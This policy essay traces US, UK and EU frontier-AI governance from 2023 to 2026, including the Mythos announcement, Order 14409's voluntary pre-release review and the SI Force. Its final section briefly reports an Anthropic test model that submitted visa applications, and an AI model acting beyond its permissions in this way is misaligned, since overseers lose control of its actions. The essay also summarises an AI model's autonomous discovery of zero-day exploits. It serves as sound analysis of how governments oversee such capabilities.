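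On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) begins with his complaint that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, then lists duties that would suit any testing body. The center was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. The four test subjects in Biden's order had been hacking, biological weapons, influence and self-copying, and Lutnick's examples omitted the last two. New duties included checking foreign models for back doors and resisting foreign regulation of American technology.

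The AI Action Plan of 23 July, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, contains the same mixture. Its first chapter says Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award funding. It also describes the release of a model as "fundamentally up to the developer", which rules out anything like a compulsory hold.

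A later chapter of the AI Action Plan warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, and gives CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models together with their developers. Because American models are ahead, the plan treats their dangers as a preview of what foreign adversaries will have. Bullock (2025) was "particularly excited" about this part of the plan in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, published by the legal research group LawAI. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, suggests that the evaluations might eventually lead to regulation by other agencies, though CAISI itself cannot issue rules.

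### What survived in Washington

| Instrument | Legal basis | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting duty in Order 14110 | Executive order using the Defense Production Act | Revoked, January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department decision | Renamed CAISI, June 2025; testing kept |
| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Non-binding memoranda | Kept, then rewritten |
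| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance | Kept, but the Action Plan ordered cuts to passages on misinformation, diversity and climate change |
| Bletchley Declaration | None; a political statement | Never formally withdrawn |
| SB 1047 | Proposed state law | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| Order 14179 | Executive order | New in 2025; no duties on developers |
| AI Action Plan | Policy document written under Order 14179 | New in 2025; no duties on developers |

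Trump revoked the reporting duty, the only one of these instruments that bound frontier developers by law. The instruments that relied on developers' cooperation all remained in some form.

Official language changed far more than the testers' work did. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. Carvao is right about the message Lutnick wanted to send, but MacKenzie has the better case on the work itself, because CAISI kept testing unreleased models. However, its published total of evaluations doesn't show whether testing went faster or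 slower than it would have under the old name.

Congress set aside up to $10 million to establish the institute in 2024 and approved up to $10 million to expand CAISI in January 2026, according to Goldman (2026), *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still considered the center underfunded compared with its foreign counterparts. The center's leadership was less stable than its funding. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left shortly after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In 2026 the administration dismissed another director, Collin Burns, within days, and officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment.

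The government did lose one real power, which was to require every large developer to report what it was training. The 2024 testing agreements covered only Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, Microsoft and xAI did not announce theirs until May 2026, more than fifteen months after the revocation. In between, those three companies had no duty to report and no public testing agreement with the government.

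### Britain and the European Union

Britain made a similar turn under a single government. The Labour Party won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, reportedly because ministers wanted to align with the United States. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The testers kept their jobs, as they did in the United States. When American officials began to consider a formal review process in spring 2026, the options they discussed included a British approach, according to a New York Times report that Platformer quotes.

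The European Union had much more to undo than the United States, where Trump revoked Biden's order with one signature. The EU's AI Act is legislation that binds companies in every member state. It entered into force in August 2024, with different parts taking effect on different dates. The European Commission proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amendments, which postponed part of the Act, took effect about eight months after the proposal, on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

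The postponed rules cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, sixteen months longer than before. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the deadline moved from August 2027 to August 2028. One official reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Lawmakers also relaxed data-protection limits on some testing for bias.

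In other respects they made the Act stricter. They added two bans that take effect on 2 December 2026. One covers software that produces fake nude images of people without their consent, and followed a scandal over Musk's chatbot Grok. They also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The AI Act's rules for frontier models are in a different part of the law, and lawmakers did not change their dates. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. According to the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions' account of the May deal, the AI Office's enforcement would still begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission will have a standing power to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though companies do not need approval before release. It is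 therefore misleading to say that Europe delayed the AI Act where frontier AI is concerned. The Commission's withdrawal of a planned directive on legal liability in early 2025 is a clearer sign of European retreat.

### Party, attention or rivalry?

The change of party best explains the timing of the American reversal. Republicans had promised before the election to revoke Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it within hours of taking office, along with dozens of Biden's orders on unrelated subjects. If a Republican president had signed the same order in 2023, it might well have remained in force after January 2025.

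Party affiliation explains much less elsewhere. In California, a Democratic governor vetoed a Democratic senator's bill, and Democratic members of Congress had urged him to do so. In Britain, the incoming party had promised more regulation. Not all Republicans wanted less regulation. While Vance was in Paris, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was promoting a bill to restrict AI research and investment involving China, as the Internet Governance Project pointed out.

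There is some evidence that attention to safety had faded. In an NPR report from a Paris summit, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (Shivaram, 2025), the host introduced the summit series as "becoming less and less about safety". The Internet Governance Project's commentator attended a Washington policy conference that same week and found that the people warning of AI doom "had lost their voice". But this commentator favours free markets in technology and calls the events of 2023 a panic, and a single conference is thin evidence. Fading attention is also a poor explanation for Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which came at the height of an argument that had drawn in Musk, Pelosi and much of the industry. Inattention may have mattered more afterwards, by making the revocation easier.

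Economic rivalry was shaping policy before the election. In October 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called in a speech for full-speed investment in AI to keep the country ahead of China. According to the AI Now Institute, a memorandum from Biden the same month recast a public research programme as a matter of national competitiveness. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the same day as the revocation and too late to have caused it. Accounts of the turn often mention DeepSeek because the cheap and capable model alarmed American investors.

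The United States was already competing with China before 2023, though. It restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, and a year later both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. Competition alone therefore can't explain why the United States moved towards oversight in 2023 and away from it in 2025.

The fear of losing an AI race to China helps explain which measures officials kept. To someone with that fear, a reporting duty is a burden that American companies bear and Chinese ones don't. Tests of whether models can help with hacking or weapons are easier to defend because they give the government early warning of what its rivals will be able to do, and the Action Plan defends them on those grounds. Officials therefore kept a testing body even as they deregulated AI in 2025, provided that it tested for threats to national security and left release decisions to the companies.

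## Why did the White House bring back pre-release review in 2026?

The Action Plan of July 2025 left release decisions to developers. Anthropic later announced a model that it considered too dangerous to offer to the public. Less than eleven months after the plan, President Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release.

### Mythos and the first warnings

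Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but its announcement on 7 April 2026 was almost entirely about hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of the flaws without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

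Developers had already patched these examples, so outsiders could check them. Many of the other flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes of the details, which it could use later to prove it had known them.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The model reportedly still reached some unauthorised users, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*.

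Some of the partners also gave warnings. HackerMouse's *Claude Mythos Preview* quotes Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, as saying that AI had "crossed a threshold" and that the old ways of hardening systems were no longer enough. Cisco and two other partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so they had a commercial reason to sound urgent.

Officials took the warnings seriously anyway. Within three days of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large banks to discuss the threat. Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, but he warned AI company chiefs on a call that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. Sarkari Forms' *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into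 chaos* reproduces this account from the Wall Street Journal.

It is unclear whether Vance's concern began with Mythos. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* presents the call as a response to the model's discoveries. Awesome Capital's *Axios* (2026), a blog post relaying a CNBC report, dates a call by Vance and Bessent to a week before the announcement. Both accounts could be right, since Anthropic had been discussing the model with officials before announcing it.

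### An informal veto

In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the reasons were security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that its talks with the government about adding partners were collaborative, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

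Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes the result as a kind of ad hoc licensing for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but officials did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to it. The restriction on Mythos didn't last long. On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic said it had added another 150 organisations (Fortune, 2026), more than twice the expansion the White House had opposed.

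By the time of the Mythos announcement, the White House had lost its leading sceptic of AI regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, stepped down as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency on 26 March. Reuters reported that he said his time as a special government employee had run out. That status allows 130 days of government work alongside a private job, and the Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026) notes that he had held the position for more than a year. He became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and could still call the president.

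On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a formal review of new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that some officials preferred a system that would give the government first access without letting it block a release. The eventual order took this approach.

The next day CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST, the agreements allowed classified testing and let evaluators from other agencies take part. Five leading American developers had therefore agreed to pre-release testing without a presidential order. But as Kahn points out, CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the intelligence agencies' hacking skills. This gave those agencies an argument for taking over.

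### How ninety days became thirty

Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested in May that the government might license AI models much as the FDA approves drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rejected the idea, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department wanted to keep model testing at CAISI, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take it over. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already leading much of the response to Mythos.

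LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* summarises a Politico report that divided the president's advisers into three camps. Sacks wanted as little interference with the industry as possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions because he feared foreign adversaries would turn the models into weapons. Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models.

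The draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May took the approach Wiles and Bessent favoured, with a review window of up to 90 days. Technology executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony when he called it off. Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had reportedly indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose the plan, but he now told Trump that voluntary vetting would be de facto licensing and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

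A technology industry source also raised more practical complaints with Axios. The source asked what the Treasury knew about software vulnerabilities, and whether a company that had given its model to the US government for 90 days could still show it to allied governments' testers.

Wiles and Bessent revived the order with Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies had told officials that they could not put off a decision forever, because the models kept getting more powerful. Sacks joined a meeting by phone on 1 June. Trump approved a 30-day version that night and signed it the next day, without a public ceremony. The companies had asked for 14 days, according to The Western Journal's *Trump Signs Modified AI Executive Order Behind Closed Doors*.

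The Washington Post compared the order with a leaked draft and found that the rest of the text had hardly changed, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 dealt with the complaint about delay, but not with Sacks's larger worry, because a later administration could make a 30-day review compulsory as easily as a 90-day one.

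### What Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out the whole review scheme in about a page. It requires officials to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework through which developers can submit their models, both within 60 days, by 1 August.

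Officials must also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no number and no other definition. It assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Read strictly, this phrase refers to setting the threshold, and the order does not name an official to apply it to a particular model. In practice the two decisions are hard to separate, because a model's score determines whether it is covered. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, but the government has no deadline for answering and shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

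The order puts three departments jointly in charge of the scheme: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Secondary accounts describe the arrangement differently. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a consortium led by the NSA. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* names the NSA, CISA and NIST as the agencies building the test.

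The departments must consult the White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; and the Commerce Department, through NIST. So the NSA leads on the threshold but not on the scheme as a whole, and NIST is only an adviser. On the threshold, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, others in the Department of War, and CISA, but doesn't have to consult Commerce. The order also doesn't mention CAISI, so the government's most experienced testers of frontier models have no guaranteed part in deciding which models the scheme covers.

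Under the order, developers of covered models can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the models to "other trusted partners". WIRED and several other outlets instead describe this as 30 days before public release. Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, so a window counted back from public release would never have opened for that model. Some partners had been using it for several weeks by 7 April, so under the order's wording the government's 30 days would probably have begun in February.

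The framework also lets developers work with the government to choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how long partners can have a model before its public release. The government's role in choosing them could matter more than the 30 days, because a security company with early access to a model like Mythos can sell fixes that its competitors cannot.

Under clause 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite Section 3 as their authority for licensing, but the clause does not prevent them from using another law, and Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a company that found the voluntary review compulsory in practice could not sue under clause 3(c).

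Most of the other provisions concern cyber defence, which comes first in the White House fact sheet issued at the signing, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening federal networks. The Treasury had the same time to form a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

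### Set beside Biden's order

| | Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Order 14409 (Trump, 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty on developers | Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act | None; developers volunteer |
| Trigger | Published amounts of training computation | Classified test of hacking ability |
| What the government gets | Training plans, details of weight security, results of the company's own tests | Access to the model |
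| When | On an ongoing basis, with no link to release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, hacking, influence, self-copying | Hacking |
| Large computing clusters | Owners must report them | Not mentioned |
| Early users | Not mentioned | Developer and government choose them together |
| Power to block release | None | None |

Trump's order is much narrower than Biden's. It covers only hacking, and it omits the reports in which companies told Biden's officials what they were training and how they protected the weights. A presidential memorandum signed three days later partly fills this gap by directing defence and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres. Trump's order also leaves out privacy, discrimination by algorithms and disruption to jobs, all of which Biden's order dealt with, according to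 AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023).

If companies take part, Trump's order allows a stronger examination than Biden's did. Biden's officials could require a company to report on its own tests, but the reports weren't tied to any particular time. Under Trump's order, government experts can test the model themselves while the company can still change it. The trigger for review also matches the danger better, because it depends on what a model can do rather than how much computing power was used to train it. But Biden's threshold was public, so a company could work out for itself whether the rules applied.

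*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the benchmark is a stronger basis for review than Biden's order, and that a compulsory regime would need something like it. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the scheme largely extends CAISI's existing agreements to more agencies and is unlikely to change how companies behave. CSIS is right about the companies' legal position, but moving the threshold from a civilian standards body to an intelligence agency was a substantial change.

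### Why the White House turned

The White House brought back review mostly because of evidence about AI's hacking ability. Platformer wrote, "What changed? Mythos". The bank meeting followed the Mythos announcement within days, and the tests in the order cover hacking, the one ability that had alarmed officials. GPT-5.5 soon showed that the danger wasn't limited to Anthropic's models. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) recalls being told by someone in national security that "No one cared about AI until Mythos". Rinehart dislikes what followed, so this account is unlikely to be biased in the order's favor.

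The White House cyber office had been working on a framework for AI testing before Mythos came out, according to one of the two sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). This is some evidence that Mythos did not prompt the return to pre-release review. However, the framework was for AI that federal, state and local governments planned to use themselves. Officials could have adopted it and still let developers decide when to release a model to everyone else.

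Staff changes made the reversal easier. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's *AI*, lists Sacks's departure among three causes, along with Mythos and new AI rules abroad. The timing fits, since Sacks left twelve days before the announcement and Wiles and Bessent then took charge. But his presence does not seem to have been the main obstacle. He helped stop the order on 21 May, after he had left the job, yet it came back within two weeks, nearly intact, because the models still existed and some of the largest companies wanted a settled procedure.

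Public hostility to AI is harder to connect to the decision. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter that week urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. The day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release, and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its figures should be read with some caution, though other polls also found that most Americans wanted more regulation.

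Public opinion seems unlikely to have been the main reason for the order, though it may have made signing it politically safer before the midterm elections. Much of the public's worry was about jobs, children and data centres, which the order does not address. WIRED's account of how the order was revived mentions senior aides and company executives but no polls. An administration responding mainly to voters would probably not have signed the order in private and insisted that the review was voluntary.

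The quarrel with Anthropic had begun earlier in the year, when the company refused to allow the military "all lawful uses" of its models because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Trump told agencies to stop using its products, an instruction that was on hold during the court battle. When Mythos appeared, agencies wanted to use it. Wiles and Bessent met Amodei on 17 April. An opponent inside the administration complained that the company was using its "Mythos cyber weapon" to make friends in government, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

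Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may help explain why officials restricted it more tightly than OpenAI in April. It does not explain the order well, because the order applies to every developer and does not change the supply-chain designation. Anthropic had supported the 90-day draft and welcomed the final version. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which had no such dispute, said the order "gets the balance right".

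## How has the 2026 review worked in practice?

Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August 2026 to work out how the voluntary review would run, but they intervened well before then. In June an export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later OpenAI cut back the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Neither intervention followed the procedure in the order.

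### The directive against Anthropic

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. Both models already had users, so this was a recall rather than a pre-release review. The order's thirty-day window had already closed, because it ends when a developer gives a model to its first trusted partners. Officials used export-control law instead. Under the U.S. Code, a wilful violation of that law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic therefore could not ignore the letter, whereas a developer can decline the voluntary review without breaking any law.

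The legal grounds for export controls are national security and foreign policy. The worry here was presumably that foreigners would use the models for hacking, the ability that had alarmed officials since Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, who runs the technology policy team at the liberal Center for American Progress, treats the directive as one of a series of steps that began with that announcement. Conner is a severe critic of the administration, but he accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

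The letter required Anthropic to deny access to all foreign nationals, wherever they were. If it had named foreign countries instead, Anthropic could have blocked connections from abroad and kept selling at home. But a company that sells over the internet rarely knows its customers' citizenship, because it has only an email address, a payment card and a rough location for each of them. On its face, the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Withdrawing both models from everyone was probably the only way to be sure of complying at short notice. This cut off every American customer too, including any who were using the models to repair their own software.

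The models were unavailable for 18 days. A lawsuit challenged the directive on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew it in a second letter on 30 June, allowing Anthropic to offer both models again. The withdrawal also made it less likely that a court would decide whether export-control law permits such a directive, so the government could try the same approach with another company.

### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

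OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while the directive against Anthropic was still in force. It had planned to open the model to everyone that day, but instead gave access to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said in its announcement, which the Center for American Progress quotes, that it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". Sam Altman's post began "Bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The restriction had lasted twelve days, eight of them after Commerce dropped the Anthropic directive.

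Officials still had five weeks to finish the framework when GPT-5.6 came out, so they were improvising. The delay came between the model's release to trusted partners and its release to the public, and the order does not limit how long that period can last. The dispute in May over whether the review should last 90 days or 30 therefore did not affect this launch.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
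| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage | After release | At launch |
| Instrument | Export-control directive | Request from the government |
| Who went without | Everyone | Everyone outside a small group of partners |
| Length | 18 days | 12 days |
| How it ended | Second letter from Commerce | Government approval, as Axios reported |
| Legal penalty for refusing | Fines and prison | None |

### The framework nobody has published

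On 3 August, the first working day after the order's deadline, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but would not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, staff from leading technology companies, including at least some that the framework is meant to cover, went to the White House to review it. Congress had no such briefing, and several senators wrote to the administration asking for information.

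Ten weeks later, the framework's text was still secret, and Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. The last question matters most to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models.

There is a fair case for classifying the benchmark, as the order calls for. Publishing the test tasks would let developers train their models to do well on them, and might show hackers which abilities worry the NSA most. These reasons don't justify keeping the procedure secret. An attacker gains nothing from learning whether a company may release its model if the government has not replied by day 30, or whether a repaired version restarts the count. Companies need to know these rules to plan a launch, and Congress needs to know them to tell whether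 officials are treating competitors alike.

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from three people who spoke to Politico anonymously. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the review would focus on the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and exempt open-weight models.

The exemption makes some practical sense. Open-weight models were less capable than the best American models, and many come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. Reviewing only American open-weight models would burden domestic companies but not their Chinese competitors. The administration also wants American developers to stay ahead of China.

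The order could already exclude weak models by setting a minimum score on the hacking benchmark. Any open-weight model below that score would have escaped review without a special rule. The exemption for open-weight models therefore affects only those good enough at hacking to cross the threshold. Review before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

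The leaks leave CAISI's role unclear. The White House seems to have kept the center at a distance even before Trump signed the order. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to take down its announcement of new testing agreements shortly after posting it because the White House was still working out the order (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026).

### Is the review voluntary?

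Conner calls the system de facto licensing because, by his account, the government decided over the summer what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the company could release it to the public. A licensing agency makes the same decisions, but Congress never gave anyone the power to make them for AI. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. He sees the directive against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and thinks OpenAI's behaviour two weeks later shows that the threat worked.

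Conner's hostility to Trump's use of power is unsurprising, since he writes for a think tank close to the Democrats. But Dean Ball, who worked on the 2025 Action Plan as a White House adviser, also calls the arrangement de facto licensing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go almost as far in *The strongest AI bills yet*, writing that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

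In a second version of the argument, the compulsion comes from government purchasing. A company that declines a White House request may be bidding for a Pentagon contract at the same time. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year had shown what such a company could lose. OpenAI almost certainly knew of this risk, since it signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, as the Center for American Progress points out.

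The administration denies that it licenses models. Clause 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the review scheme authorises licensing, and officials have consistently called the framework voluntary. Vice President Vance, speaking at the White House in late September, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

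The denial is correct about the order itself but harder to reconcile with the two June cases. The Anthropic directive was a mandatory licence requirement, imposed under a different law on a company that had supported the order ten days earlier. It is therefore weak evidence that officials punish companies for refusing review, though it is good evidence of what they can do to a company if they choose.

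The GPT-5.6 launch is better evidence for Conner, even though the government used no legal power, because it shows what OpenAI would have done otherwise. The company had a launch planned, changed it on the day because officials asked, described the change as bad news, and waited for approval before going further. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, since twelve days is a short delay and goodwill in Washington is valuable. But if it had considered itself free to refuse, it would probably have described the delay as its own decision.

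Government purchasing probably mattered less than Conner's account of the contracts implies. The dispute with the Pentagon put Anthropic's government business at risk, but the company kept selling to everyone else. The June directive stopped those sales immediately. For a company with mostly private customers, such a directive is much worse than losing a government contract, and OpenAI had seen this happen to Anthropic two weeks before its own launch.

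So de facto licensing is a fair description of how the government treated the leading American developers in June. It's less certain that the description still fits after August, because both cases came before the framework existed. The clearest evidence against it would be a company that turned down a review, released its model anyway and suffered no consequences. While the rules remain secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether the government or the company caused a later delay.

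Companies had less recourse under this arrangement than they would under licensing. An applicant for a licence can usually see the criteria and challenge a refusal in court. Someone did challenge the directive against Anthropic, but OpenAI had received only a request, which left it nothing to appeal. Conner worries that such informality invites favouritism. He imagines officials accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and turning down the Democratic National Committee, without the public ever finding out. Nothing in the order rules this out.

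As a remedy, he wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. Written rules of this kind would be harder to abandon than the present practice, which is based on requests. Officials can end that practice by no longer making requests, without having to revoke any document.

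### The September accord

In mid-September Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei had called for and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis had endorsed. On 29 September he met executives of the largest AI companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary safety accord. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, did not sign.

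Rejecting a slowdown is compatible with signing a safety accord, because none of the accord's reported commitments delays the training or release of a model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump later called the accord "morally binding", while Semafor described it as "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

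Trump also signed an executive order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The new term is used in the name of a new task force and probably explains the latest change to CAISI's name.

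### The SI Force

Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, on Truth Social on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Susie Wiles, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

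Trump assigned the group to coordinate federal work on AI and the government's dealings with companies, consumer groups, religious organisations and others. He did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day. The group adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI.

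The group's legal basis looks weak. A president needs no statute to make his own officials work together, and Trump appears to have created the group by announcement, with the charter following eleven days later. But a committee set up this way cannot bind companies unless a law already gives one of its members the power to do so, and the next president could dissolve it immediately on taking office.

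Some of its members do have such powers. Ferguson's commission, the FTC, can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has long used that power against firms that break their own published privacy policies. It might try the same argument against a company that publicly promised to hire a safety auditor and did not. It would have to show that the promise mattered to the company's customers, which would be harder than in a privacy case. This is one way a voluntary promise could gain some legal force, though no one has tested it on the accord.

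The first meeting produced a warning and a request for a report. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the leaders told AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents either. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Participants did not discuss any new laws or rules, so the leaders did not tie their warning to a penalty, though companies that remember June may still take it seriously.

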